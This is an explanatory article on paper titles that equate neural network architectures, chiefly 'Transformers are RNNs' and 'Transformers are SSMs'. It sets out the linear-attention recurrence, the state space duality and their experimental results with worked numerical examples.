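# Paper titles that equate neural network architectures, such as "Transformers are RNNs"

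## What a title of the form "X are Y" can assert

Some machine learning papers have titles that equate two kinds of neural network. The two main examples are *Transformers are RNNs* (2020), by Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, and *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), by Dao and Gu. A transformer is the kind of network behind most large language models. An RNN, or recurrent neural network, is an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. An SSM, or state space model, is a relative of the RNN with a simpler update rule. Each paper proves that certain formulas from one family give the same outputs as certain formulas from the other. Readers can still dispute what "are" means in each title and which transformers it applies to.

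The 2020 title was somewhat surprising because it seemed to classify transformers as RNNs, the architecture they were introduced to replace. When Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), they described it as "eschewing recurrence" and relying on an operation called attention. They avoided recurrence because an RNN has to finish one step before it can start the next, so parallel hardware cannot speed up its training on a single long sequence.

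### The three kinds of model

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Katharopoulos and colleagues write layer $l$ as

$$T_l(x) = f_l(A_l(x) + x)$$

where $A_l$ is attention and $f_l$ is a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. This is why a paper with "transformers" in its title can spend nearly all of its mathematics on attention: the rest of the layer would fit just as well inside an RNN.

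To compute attention, the layer multiplies the vector at each position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, compares this to a memory that one searches by content. The query is a request, the keys are addresses, and the output is an average of the stored values, weighted by how well each address matches the request. In softmax attention, the ordinary kind, the weights come from exponentials:

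$$y_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large for training. Suppose three tokens have scaled scores of 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The exponential acts on the query and key together, so the model can't compute a key's weight before it has the query. Linear attention, the variant central to both papers, drops the softmax and scores each pair by a product of separate functions of the query and the key.

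The condition $j \le i$ under the sums is the causal mask, which lets a position use only itself and earlier positions. In practice, the software sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that training has to hide future tokens because a model that generates text from left to right does not have them. Not every transformer has this mask. In the 2017 translation model, the decoder had it, but the encoder let every position use the whole source sentence. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) distinguishes encoders from decoders by the mask. An encoder's output at the first position can depend on the last token, which a model reading from left to right has not reached yet. The claims about recurrence therefore concern causal transformers, although neither title includes the word "causal".

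Because of the mask, adding a token at the end of the sequence doesn't change the keys and values at earlier positions, so the software can store them in a key-value cache. For each new token, the model computes one query, one key and one value, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with every stored key. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) shows that the computation for each new token then grows in proportion to the length of the text so far, whereas recomputing everything would make it grow with the square of the length. However, the cache needs more memory as the text gets longer. For LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) reports a cache of 0.28 gigabytes at 512 tokens and 2.18 gigabytes at 4,096.

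An RNN has no such store. It keeps a hidden state $h_t$ and updates it at every step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the input and $y_t$ the output. In a conventional RNN the state has the same size after ten tokens as after ten thousand, so the model has to squeeze whatever it will need later into a fixed number of slots. But nothing in the two equations fixes the size of $h_t$. Oren and colleagues build on that silence. They define a "multi-state" RNN whose state is a matrix with $g(t)$ rows at step $t$ (this $g$ is a row count, unrelated to the output function above). If $g(t)$ is always 1, the model is a conventional RNN. If $g(t)$ increases with $t$, the model has a growing state. Whether a thing with a growing state deserves the name "RNN" is one of the main points of contention over these titles.

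An SSM is stricter. Its update is linear:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

An SSM's state holds $N$ numbers, where $N is chosen in advance, and the update from one step to the next has no squashing function. In early SSMs the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ were the same at every step; Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, lets them vary with the input. Dao and Gu regard SSMs as a type of RNN, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists Mamba among recurrent architectures. So "SSMs are RNNs" is easy to accept, and "transformers are SSMs" is a stronger claim than "transformers are RNNs" because it puts transformers in a smaller class.

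### Four readings of "are"

A sentence of the form "X are Y" doesn't specify how many X it is about. Linguists and philosophers call such sentences generics, which Leslie, in *Generics*, describes as general claims about kinds made without words such as "all" or "most". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives contrasting examples. "Dogs are mammals" seems to be true only if every dog is a mammal. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females lay them. "Books are paperbacks" is false, and would be false even if most books were paperbacks. A title about network architectures could work like any of these examples, and it has at least four possible readings.

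On the coincidence reading, "X are Y" means that the two classes have the same members. For example, equilateral triangles are equiangular triangles, because every triangle with equal sides has equal angles and vice versa. On this reading, "Transformers are RNNs" would mean that every transformer is an RNN and every RNN is a transformer. Neither paper is meant to show anything so broad.

On the inclusion reading, "X are Y" means that every X is a Y, but not that every Y is an X, just as all squares are rectangles but not all rectangles are squares. Most people would probably read a title like "Transformers are RNNs" this way, because "RNNs", like "mammals", names a class. A single transformer outside that class would then make the title false.

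On the restricted reading, "X are Y" means that some X, which the speaker could specify, are Y. For example, "Rectangles are squares" is false as a statement of inclusion, but a speaker who has been discussing only rectangles with equal sides can correctly say it about those. Adding the missing words makes the sentence true. In machine learning, the missing words are a scope qualifier, such as "linear" in "linear attention".

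Finally, "X are Y" can assert a resemblance. "Cities are organisms" highlights that cities take in supplies, expel waste and grow, and the fact that cities have no cells doesn't refute it. Read this way, "transformers are RNNs" means that it helps to think of the two together, which no theorem could prove or disprove.

A writer can make an "X are Y" claim that looks false true by narrowing X or by widening Y, and the two are easy to confuse. "Rectangles are squares" is true if "rectangles" covers only those with equal sides, or if "squares" covers any figure with four right angles, but the reader learns something different in each case. Work on transformers uses both methods. Restricting attention to linear attention narrows "transformers", and allowing a growing state widens "RNNs".

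### Exact, approximate and limiting equality

Every reading except resemblance needs a standard for when a transformer counts as an RNN. The strictest is exact equality, where the two models return the same outputs for every input sequence, ignoring rounding. An approximation returns nearby outputs, as 22/7 is near π. A limiting equality holds only at the end of an infinite process, as 0.333... equals one third only if the threes never end.

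Softmax attention supplies a case of each. The exponential has the series

$$e^{x} = 1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x^3}{6} + \cdots$$

and Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, use it to rewrite the numerator of softmax attention as an infinite sum of RNNs, one for each power of $x$. The whole sum is a limiting equality. The term in $x$ alone is a simple form of linear attention, which Mongaras and Larson accordingly describe as a first-order approximation of softmax attention. Yet that same linear attention equals its own recurrent form exactly. "Linear attention is an RNN" and "linear attention approximates softmax attention" can both be true, and a reader who runs them together will come away believing that softmax attention is exactly an RNN with a small state.

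The accuracy of the approximation depends on the scores. At $x = 1$ the four terms printed above add up to 2.67, within 2% of the true 2.72. At $x = 5$ they add up to 39, but the true value is 148. Adding terms improves the approximation but takes more memory, because the RNN for the $n$-th power needs a state with $d^n$ rows. Vaswani and colleagues used queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each in every attention head (one of several copies of attention that run side by side in a layer). At that size, the state for the cubic term alone holds about 16.8 million numbers per head, as many as a key-value cache for some 131,000 tokens. The full series needs an infinite state. *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion from control theory, showing that softmax attention fits its general recurrent form only if the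 hidden state has infinitely many dimensions.

Equal performance is a weaker claim than any of these. Mongaras and Larson also trained models of about 300 million parameters with a simple vector norm in place of the softmax denominator, and the training loss closely followed that of ordinary softmax attention. This is good evidence about what the denominator does for a model, but the two formulas are not equal, because they return different outputs for the same queries, keys and values.

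### The same function at a different cost

Even when two sequence models compute exactly the same function, they can compute it in different ways. Similarly, insertion sort and merge sort turn every list into the same sorted list, but programmers consider them different algorithms, and insertion sort usually takes far longer on a long list. Take the recurrence $h_t = \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1} + x_t$, starting from zero, with inputs 4, 2 and 6. Step by step, the state goes 4, 4, 8. One can also compute the last value directly from the inputs, as $6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4 = 8$. For a thousand inputs, the recurrence takes a thousand updates, while computing every output directly takes 500,500 terms. But the direct sums don't depend on one another, so a parallel processor can work on all of them at once.

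Dao and Gu's structured state space duality is a result of this type for certain SSMs and certain masked linear attention layers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *On Structured State-Space Duality* that the same transformation has "two algorithmic realizations", one that takes linear time in the sequence length and one that takes quadratic time.

Vaswani and colleagues set out the trade-off for conventional designs in a table. With $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$, a self-attention layer takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$. Attention therefore takes fewer operations only when $n$ is smaller than $d$, which was 512 in their base model. But attention needs a constant number of sequential steps, while the recurrent layer needs $n$. Recurrence has the advantage in memory during generation, because the key-value cache grows with every token, whereas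 a linear attention layer in recurrent form overwrites a state of constant size, as *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) describes.

If two formulas share the same parameters and always give the same outputs, training can use whichever is faster and produce the same model. If they have different parameters, an equality shows only that some setting of one matches a given setting of the other, and training may never reach that setting.

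### Which reading each position adopts

The titles are arguably true if they mean that every causal transformer is an RNN, in a broad sense of the term. Katharopoulos and colleagues write that "any transformer layer with causal masking" can be expressed as a model that modifies an internal state and then predicts an output. Oren and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating the key-value cache as a state that grows.

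Those who deny that ordinary transformers are RNNs also read the titles to mean that every X is a Y, but they require an RNN to have a state of fixed size and to match the transformer exactly. They rely on a result, stated by Hu and colleagues, that no RNN of fixed size can represent softmax self-attention exactly.

People who defend the titles as harmless shorthand adopt the restricted reading. They cite a first-page footnote in *Transformers are SSMs*, where Dao and Gu write that their connections "only relate to certain flavors of attention" and call the title an homage to the 2020 paper *Transformers are RNNs*.

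## What "Transformers are RNNs" proved in 2020

Katharopoulos and colleagues wanted transformers to need less computation on long sequences. They replaced softmax attention with linear attention, then showed that a causal layer with linear attention has a recurrent form with exactly the same outputs. The proof is short, and its main step moves one factor outside a sum.

### The derivation

Katharopoulos and colleagues begin by allowing any similarity score in place of softmax attention's exponential. Without a causal mask, and with $N$ tokens in the sequence, the output at position $i$ becomes

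$$y_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}(q_i, k_j)\, v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}(q_i, k_j)}$$

Setting $\mathrm{sim}(q,k) = \exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d})$ gives back softmax attention. The only condition on the score is that it can't be negative.

They then choose a score that splits into a part for the query and a part for the key. A feature map $\phi$ turns a vector of $d$ numbers into a vector of $C$ numbers, and the score is the dot product of the two results, $\phi(q)^{\top}\phi(k)$. After this substitution, $\phi(q_i)$ appears in every term of both sums. It doesn't depend on $j$, so it can come outside, just as $3 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 5 = 3 \cdot (2 + 5)$:

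$$y_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^{\top} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \phi(k_j)\, v_j^{\top}}{\phi(q_i)^{\top} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \phi(k_j)}$$

The product $\phi(k_j)\, v_j^{\top}$ is a table with $C$ rows and $M$ columns, where $M$ is the length of a value vector. Each entry is one feature of the key times one number from the value. Neither sum involves the query, so the layer can compute both sums once and use them for all $N$ queries.

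The saving is easier to see in matrix form. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens as rows, the numerator satisfies

$$\left(\phi(Q)\,\phi(K)^{\top}\right) V = \phi(Q) \left(\phi(K)^{\top} V\right)$$

because matrix multiplication is associative: moving the brackets doesn't change the answer. It does change the size of the intermediate result. The left side first builds a table of scores for every pair of tokens, and the right side builds a table of $C$ by $M$. For 10,000 tokens with $C = M = 32$, that is 100 million numbers on the left and 1,024 on the right.

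With a causal mask, the sums for position $i$ stop at $i$. Call them

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \phi(k_j)\, v_j^{\top}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \phi(k_j)$$

Each of these differs from its predecessor by a single term, so the layer never has to add up the whole history again. Starting from $S_0 = 0$ and $Z_0 = 0$, it computes

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\, v_i^{\top}, \qquad Z_i = Z_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)$$

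$$o_i = f_l\!\left(\frac{\phi(q_i)^{\top} S_i}{\phi(q_i)^{\top} Z_i} + x_i\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the layer's input at step $i$, $o_i$ is its output and $f_l$ is the usual feed-forward network. The query, key and value all come from $x_i$, so each step needs only the current input and the previous state. This is the general form of an RNN, with $S$ and $Z$ together as the hidden state. The recurrence runs along the sequence and not up through the layers, so a model with several layers keeps a separate $S$ and $Z$ for each attention head in each one.

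### A worked example

The algebra works for any feature map, but a program needs a particular one. Katharopoulos and colleagues used $\phi(x) = \mathrm{elu}(x) + 1$, applied to each number in the vector. The ELU, or exponential linear unit, is a function that Clevert, Unterthiner and Hochreiter (2015) introduced in *Fast and Accurate Deep Network Learning by Exponential Linear Units (ELUs)*. In its standard form it returns $x$ when $x$ is positive and $e^x - 1$ otherwise, so adding 1 gives

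$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x > 0 \\ e^{x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The result is always positive, which keeps every score positive and the denominator above zero. A simpler function, the ReLU, returns zero for all negative inputs. Its slope there is also zero, so training would get no signal about how to adjust those inputs, and Katharopoulos and colleagues preferred the ELU for this reason. (Clevert and colleagues had wanted the ELU's negative outputs, which keep average activations near zero. Adding 1 removes them.)

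Take three tokens with two-dimensional keys and values, and let the third token's query be $(0, 1)$. The feature map turns the query into $(1, 2)$.

| Token | Key | $\phi$(key) | Value | Score against the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (10, 0) | 1·2 + 2·1 = 4 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 10) | 1·2 + 2·2 = 6 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (4, 3) | (2, 4) | 1·4 + 2·3 = 10 |

Computed as attention, the scores add up to 20, so the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The output is

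$$0.2\,(10, 0) + 0.3\,(0, 10) + 0.5\,(2, 4) = (3, 5)$$

Computed as a recurrence, the layer reads one token at a time and adds to its state:

$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 0 \\ 10 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 20 \\ 10 & 20 \end{pmatrix}, \quad S_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 28 & 36 \\ 16 & 32 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$Z_1 = (2, 1), \quad Z_2 = (4, 3), \quad Z_3 = (8, 6)$$

At the third step, multiplying the query's features $(1, 2)$ by $S_3$ gives $(28 + 32,\ 36 + 64) = (60, 100)$, and multiplying them by $Z_3$ gives $8 + 12 = 20$. Dividing the first result by the second gives $(3, 5)$ again.

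The recurrence did not reread the first two keys and values. Its state held six numbers from the first token to the third, and would still hold six after the thousandth. A key-value cache would have grown from four numbers after the first token to twelve after the third.

Softmax attention produces a different output on the same vectors, about $(2.55, 5.14)$, with weights of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.58. Replacing softmax attention with linear attention in a trained transformer therefore changes the function the model computes.

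### The theorem and the title

"Transformers are RNNs" proved that a causally masked attention layer with the score $\phi(q)^{\top}\phi(k)$ gives exactly the same outputs on every input sequence as a recurrent layer with the same weights. This holds for any feature map $\phi$ that turns a query or key into $C$ positive numbers. The recurrent layer has a state of $CM + C$ numbers per head, however long the sequence is.

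With elu(x) + 1, $C$ equals the length of the key. In the image experiments, each head had 32 dimensions, so its state holds 1,056 numbers, about as many as a key-value cache would hold after 16 or 17 tokens.

The full title is *Transformers are RNNs: Fast Autoregressive Transformers with Linear Attention*. The subtitle includes two of the theorem's conditions. "Autoregressive" implies the causal mask, because an autoregressive model generates each item from the ones before it, and "linear attention" identifies the kind of score the layer uses. But the subtitle describes the fast models that the paper introduces, so it doesn't clearly limit the word "Transformers" before the colon. The fixed state size isn't in either half of the title. Katharopoulos and colleagues meant the main title broadly, since they add that the recurrent form covers softmax attention "in theory", though the state would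 then be infinite.

### Time and memory

Softmax attention takes on the order of $N^2 \max(D, M)$ operations for a whole sequence, where $D$ is the length of a query or key. Linear attention takes on the order of $NCM$. If $D$, $C$ and $M$ are all 32, softmax attention takes $N/32$ times as many operations, ignoring constant factors. That is about 25 times as many for 784 tokens and 96 times as many for 3,072.

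The choice of feature map affects this comparison. Katharopoulos and colleagues also consider a score that squares the dot product of query and key. Its exact feature map has $D^2$ features, so it saves computation only when the sequence is longer than $D^2$. They expected this to hold for sequences of tens of thousands of tokens. Their own sequences were shorter, so they used elu(x) + 1, which adds no dimensions.

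Training a network requires gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the error. A simple implementation would store every $S_i$ to compute them, and the memory needed would cancel much of the benefit. Katharopoulos and colleagues showed that the gradients can also be computed from running sums. The gradient for a query uses a sum that runs forward from the start of the sequence. The gradients for a key and a value use sums that run backward from the end, because each key and value affects every later output. The program can therefore go through the sequence once in each direction and keep only the current sums. Total memory still grows linearly with the length of the sequence, since the inputs and outputs take up space.

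Each new token takes the same time and memory to generate as the last. The model updates $S$ and $Z$, uses them to compute the output, and discards the token's key and value.

### The image experiments and the 4,000-fold speed-up

Katharopoulos and colleagues compared linear attention with softmax attention and with Reformer, a transformer that uses hashing to find the keys most likely to match each query and skips the others.

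"Transformers are RNNs" first tested linear attention by training small four-layer models to copy sequences of up to 128 symbols. Linear attention reached the same final loss as softmax attention, and a lower one than Reformer. The paper then measured the time and memory for one training pass on artificial inputs of 512 to 65,536 tokens, on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. Softmax attention ran out of memory beyond 4,096 tokens and Reformer beyond 16,384. Linear attention was faster and used less memory at every length compared.

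For image generation, the models produced pictures one pixel value at a time. Quality was measured in bits per dimension, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each pixel value, so lower is better. On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, every model had eight layers and trained for 250 epochs (passes through the data). Softmax attention scored 0.621 and linear attention 0.644, while the two versions of Reformer scored 0.676 and 0.745. Linear attention was slightly worse than softmax, but it generated 142.8 images per second, compared with 0.45 for softmax.

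CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs, and its sequences are almost four times as long. Here each model had 16 layers and trained for seven days on one graphics card. Linear attention scored 3.40 and softmax attention 3.47. Linear attention was therefore the better use of a fixed amount of computing time on these sequences. The result doesn't show that it learns more from the same data, because the linear model completed three times as many epochs in the week.

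The abstract's figure of "up to 4000x faster" comes from CIFAR-10. The linear model generated 17.85 images per second and the softmax model 0.004, a ratio of about 4,460. However, this softmax model had no key-value cache. It used the default PyTorch implementation, which recomputed attention over the whole image so far for every new pixel value. In the supplement, Katharopoulos and colleagues added a softmax model with a cache, and they also timed the generation of a single image:

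| CIFAR-10 model | Images per second | Seconds for one image, GPU | Seconds for one image, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no cache | 0.004 | 300.1 | 8,651.4 |
| Softmax with cache | 0.32 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| Linear attention | 17.85 | 61.3 | 45.1 |

The cache alone made softmax attention 80 times faster without changing its outputs. Linear attention was about 56 times faster than cached softmax on CIFAR-10 and about 19 times faster on MNIST. Most of this further speedup comes from generating many images at once. The linear model's state is so small that one GPU could work on 10,000 MNIST images together. For a single CIFAR-10 image, linear attention was only about 15% faster than cached softmax on a GPU and 1.6 times as fast on a CPU.

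The 4,000-fold figure is accurate, but it was measured against a weak baseline. A fairer summary of the 2020 evidence would be a speed-up of around 50 times when producing long sequences in bulk, and much less when producing them one at a time.

### Speech recognition and "similar performance"

The last experiment used 80 hours of recorded speech from the Wall Street Journal dataset. The recordings averaged 800 frames (short slices of sound), and the models had to predict the phoneme, or unit of speech sound, in each frame. Katharopoulos and colleagues also tested a bidirectional LSTM, a conventional RNN that reads the recording in both directions.

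| Speech model | Phoneme error rate (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 5.12 | 2,711 |
| Linear attention | 8.08 | 824 |
| Reformer | 9.33 | 2,250 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 10.94 | 1,047 |

The linear model made about 58% more errors than the softmax model. More training would probably not have closed the gap, since all the models trained until they stopped improving and the linear model completed about four times as many epochs.

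This fits poorly with the abstract, where Katharopoulos and colleagues write that linear transformers "achieve similar performance to vanilla transformers". The introduction even names speech recognition as one of two tasks on which the linear transformer can match the ordinary one. The claim of similar performance holds for the copying and image tasks but not for speech. They acknowledge in the supplement that softmax attention is better at speech recognition, and they plotted the error rates relative to softmax in their conference slides, but someone who read only the abstract would not learn this.

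The speech models also had no causal mask, because the whole recording was available from the start, so the linear model in this experiment was not an RNN in the sense of the theorem. Its error rate is evidence about how much accuracy the model loses without softmax, but it is not evidence against the equivalence.

### Linear attention since 2020

A gap like the one in speech likely arises partly because linear attention spreads its weights more evenly than softmax attention. Suppose a one-dimensional query of 3 meets two keys, 3 and 0. Softmax attention gives the matching key more than 99.9% of the weight. With elu(x) + 1, the scores are 16 and 4, so the matching key gets only 80%. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, this dilution can hurt performance on tasks where a model must pick out particular tokens.

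Another weakness of the 2020 update rule is that it only adds to the state. If the same key arrives twice with different values, the state keeps both, and a later query gets a mixture. *MDN* (2026), a paper on a newer form of linear attention, describes how early tokens can dominate the sum and saturate the state. Later designs make room for new information in two main ways. Some multiply the old state by a decay factor at each step, so older tokens fade. Others use the delta rule, in which the layer looks up what its state already returns for the new key and writes only the difference between that and the new value. Many recent models have also dropped the feature map and use plain dot products of queries and keys, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mamba-3*.

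These changes have made linear attention much more competitive. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) reports on a language model with 48 billion parameters that combines softmax layers with a linear layer called Kimi Delta Attention, which uses both decay and the delta rule. The model did better than a full-attention model trained with the same recipe, and reportedly generated text up to six times as fast at a context of one million tokens. Lahoti and colleagues also found a speed advantage at long contexts in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. At 16,384 tokens, an optimised softmax transformer took 6.7 times as long as a linear model called Gated DeltaNet to process a prompt and generate text, though the two took almost the same time at 512 tokens.

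The fixed state still makes some tasks harder. In tests by Lahoti and colleagues, a softmax transformer with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58.4 on FDA, which requires extracting information from documents, while Gated DeltaNet scored 28.3. Developers of large models have mostly responded by combining linear and softmax attention layers. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H and Qwen3.5 among the language models that have adopted linear attention. Kimi lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 layers of full attention for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

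## What "Transformers are SSMs" proved in 2024

Katharopoulos and colleagues started from attention and derived a recurrence. Dao and Gu also worked in the other direction, writing the recurrence of an SSM as one large matrix. They showed that, for a certain kind of SSM, this matrix is the same as the matrix of scores in a linear attention layer with a decaying mask. They called this equivalence structured state space duality, or SSD.

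### From a recurrence to a matrix

Take the SSM equations from earlier, $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ and $y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$. Here $N$ is again the size of the state, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Starting from an empty state and substituting each state into the next gives, for the third token,

$$y_3 = C_3^{\top} A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_3^{\top} A_3 B_2 x_2 + C_3^{\top} B_3 x_3$$

Every output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. The weight of input $s$ in output $t$ is

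$$M_{ts} = C_t^{\top} A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s \quad \text{for } s \le t$$

and zero for later inputs. If $M$ is the $T$ by $T$ table of these weights, the whole layer is $y = Mx$. The zeros above the diagonal do the work of a causal mask.

The entries of $M$ are far from independent, because early inputs can affect later outputs only through the state. Pick a position $k$, an input at or before it and an output at or after it. The weight splits at $k$:

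$$M_{ts} = \left(C_t^{\top} A_t \cdots A_{k+1}\right)\left(A_k \cdots A_{s+1} B_s\right)$$

The first bracket is a row of $N$ numbers that depends only on the output, and the second is a column of $N$ numbers that depends only on the input. The corresponding block of $M$ is therefore a matrix with $N$ columns times a matrix with $N$ rows, so its rank is at most $N$, meaning at most $N$ of its rows are linearly independent. With 1,000 tokens and $N = 16$, the lower-left quarter of $M$ has 250,000 entries, but 16,000 numbers determine all of them.

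An $N$-semiseparable matrix is a lower-triangular matrix in which every block on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$. As shown above, an SSM with $N$ state dimensions always produces one. Researchers studying structured matrices already knew the converse, that every $N$-semiseparable matrix comes from some choice of $A$, $B$ and $C$ with $N$ state dimensions.

### The duality, with numbers

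Now suppose that each transition matrix is a single number times the identity, $A_t = a_t I$. The state then shrinks by the same factor in every dimension, and the factors move to the front:

$$M_{ts} = (a_t a_{t-1} \cdots a_{s+1})\,(C_t^{\top} B_s)$$

Put the products of decays into a table $L$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros above it. Let $C$ and $B$ hold the vectors $C_t$ and $B_s$ as rows, and let $\circ$ mean multiplication entry by entry. Then

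$$y = (L \circ C B^{\top})\,x$$

This is linear attention, with $C_t$ as the query, $B_s$ as the key, $x_s$ as the value and $L$ as the mask. The equality is exact, and any linear attention layer with a mask of this form is also an SSM of this kind. If every $a_t$ is 1, $L$ is the ordinary causal mask and the recurrence is the running sum from 2020, without its denominator.

Take three tokens and a state of two numbers, with these settings:

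| $t$ | Decay $a_t$ | Key $B_t$ | Query $C_t$ | Input $x_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 |

Computed as attention, the mask multiplies the query-key scores:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.4&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\2&3&1\\1&4&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&3&0\\0.4&3.2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

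The 0.4 in the mask is $0.8 \times 0.5$, the first token's total decay by the third step. Multiplying the right-hand table by the inputs $(10, 5, 2)$ gives outputs of 10, 25 and 26.

Computed as a recurrence, the states are

$$h_1 = (10, 0), \quad h_2 = 0.5\,(10, 0) + 5\,(1, 1) = (10, 5), \quad h_3 = 0.8\,(10, 5) + 2\,(0, 1) = (8, 6)$$

and the queries read out $10 + 0 = 10$, then $20 + 5 = 25$, then $8 + 18 = 26$.

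### What each side gives up

The attention side has no softmax and no denominator. In the example, the last row of weights adds up to 6.6, so the output isn't an average of the values. With other queries and keys, some weights would be negative. A layer can restore the denominator by adding a column of ones to the values. When Dao and Gu tried this, training became unstable for most feature maps, and they left it out.

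In return, attention gains a mask that depends on the text. Each $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the past the model keeps at that step, so a value near 0 erases almost all of the state. The mask also gives the layer information about token order, which a transformer usually gets from positional embeddings, signals added to mark each token's position.

The SSM in the equivalence is more restricted than the one in Mamba. The first Mamba uses diagonal transition matrices, so each number in the state can decay at its own rate, and each channel (one coordinate of the layer's input) has its own set of rates. SSD has one rate for the entire state, and Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, shares that rate across a head of typically 64 or 128 channels. Dao and Gu accept a slight loss of expressive power in exchange for faster training.

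The core theorem therefore covers neither the original Mamba nor softmax attention, and Dao and Gu's footnote concedes the second point.

### When fast attention has to be an SSM

"Transformers are SSMs" makes a broader claim in its introduction, that "any kernel attention method possessing a fast recurrent form must be an SSM". Kernel attention computes its scores as a product of feature maps, as in linear attention. If the claim held without conditions, it would be the best support for the title after the duality itself.

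The theorem behind the claim has conditions. It concerns layers of the form $L \circ QK^{\top}$, where $L$ can be any mask that allows fast multiplication, and it identifies the masks that let a model generate each new token at constant cost. Dao and Gu define such a mask by what happens when it multiplies a sequence $x$. Each result must depend only on the current input and the last $k$ results, for some fixed $k$:

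$$y_t = \mu_t x_t + \ell_{t1}\, y_{t-1} + \cdots + \ell_{tk}\, y_{t-k}$$

The running sum in linear attention is the case $k = 1$ with both coefficients equal to 1.

The proof moves all the $y$ terms to the left of the equation, so that a banded matrix times $y$ equals a rescaled $x$. The banded matrix has nonzero entries only on the diagonal and the $k$ places beside it. $L$ is therefore essentially the inverse of a banded matrix, and such inverses are semiseparable. This makes the mask an SSM with at most $k + 1$ state dimensions. Multiplying the mask entry by entry with scores of rank $N$ gives blocks of rank at most $(k+1)N$, so the whole layer is also an SSM.

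Dao and Gu call this definition of a fast recurrence "narrow". The sentence in the introduction is broader than what the appendix proves. For example, the theorem doesn't address layers with nonlinear updates, which could also generate each token with a constant amount of computation.

### The SSD algorithm and Mamba-2

The practical benefit of the duality is that a program can switch between the two forms in the middle of a computation. The first Mamba computed its recurrence with a scan that doesn't use the matrix-multiplication units where a modern GPU has most of its speed. The attention form does use them, but at quadratic cost. The SSD algorithm cuts the sequence into chunks and proceeds in four steps:

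1. Within each chunk, it computes outputs in the attention form, as if the state had been empty at the start.
2. For each chunk, it computes the state that the chunk's own inputs would leave behind.
3. It runs the recurrence from chunk to chunk to find the true state at each boundary.
4. It adds to each output the contribution of the state that entered its chunk.

For 4,096 tokens split into chunks of 64, the first step builds 64 small tables with about 262,000 scores in total, while full attention would build one table of 16.8 million. The recurrence in the third step takes 64 updates instead of 4,096.

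In Dao and Gu's tests, Mamba-2's algorithm was two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan, and it allowed states at least eight times as large with little slowdown. It became faster than FlashAttention-2, an optimised implementation of softmax attention, at about 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000. Those figures are for the layer alone. A complete Mamba-2 model may still train more slowly than a transformer at 2,000 tokens, because half of a transformer's layers are feed-forward layers, which run very quickly.

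"Transformers are SSMs" reports results for language models of about 2.7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over seven tests. "Transformer++" is a transformer with a modern training recipe.

| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
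|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 6.22 | 59.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 6.09 | 60.2 |
| Transformer++ | 6.13 | 60.2 |
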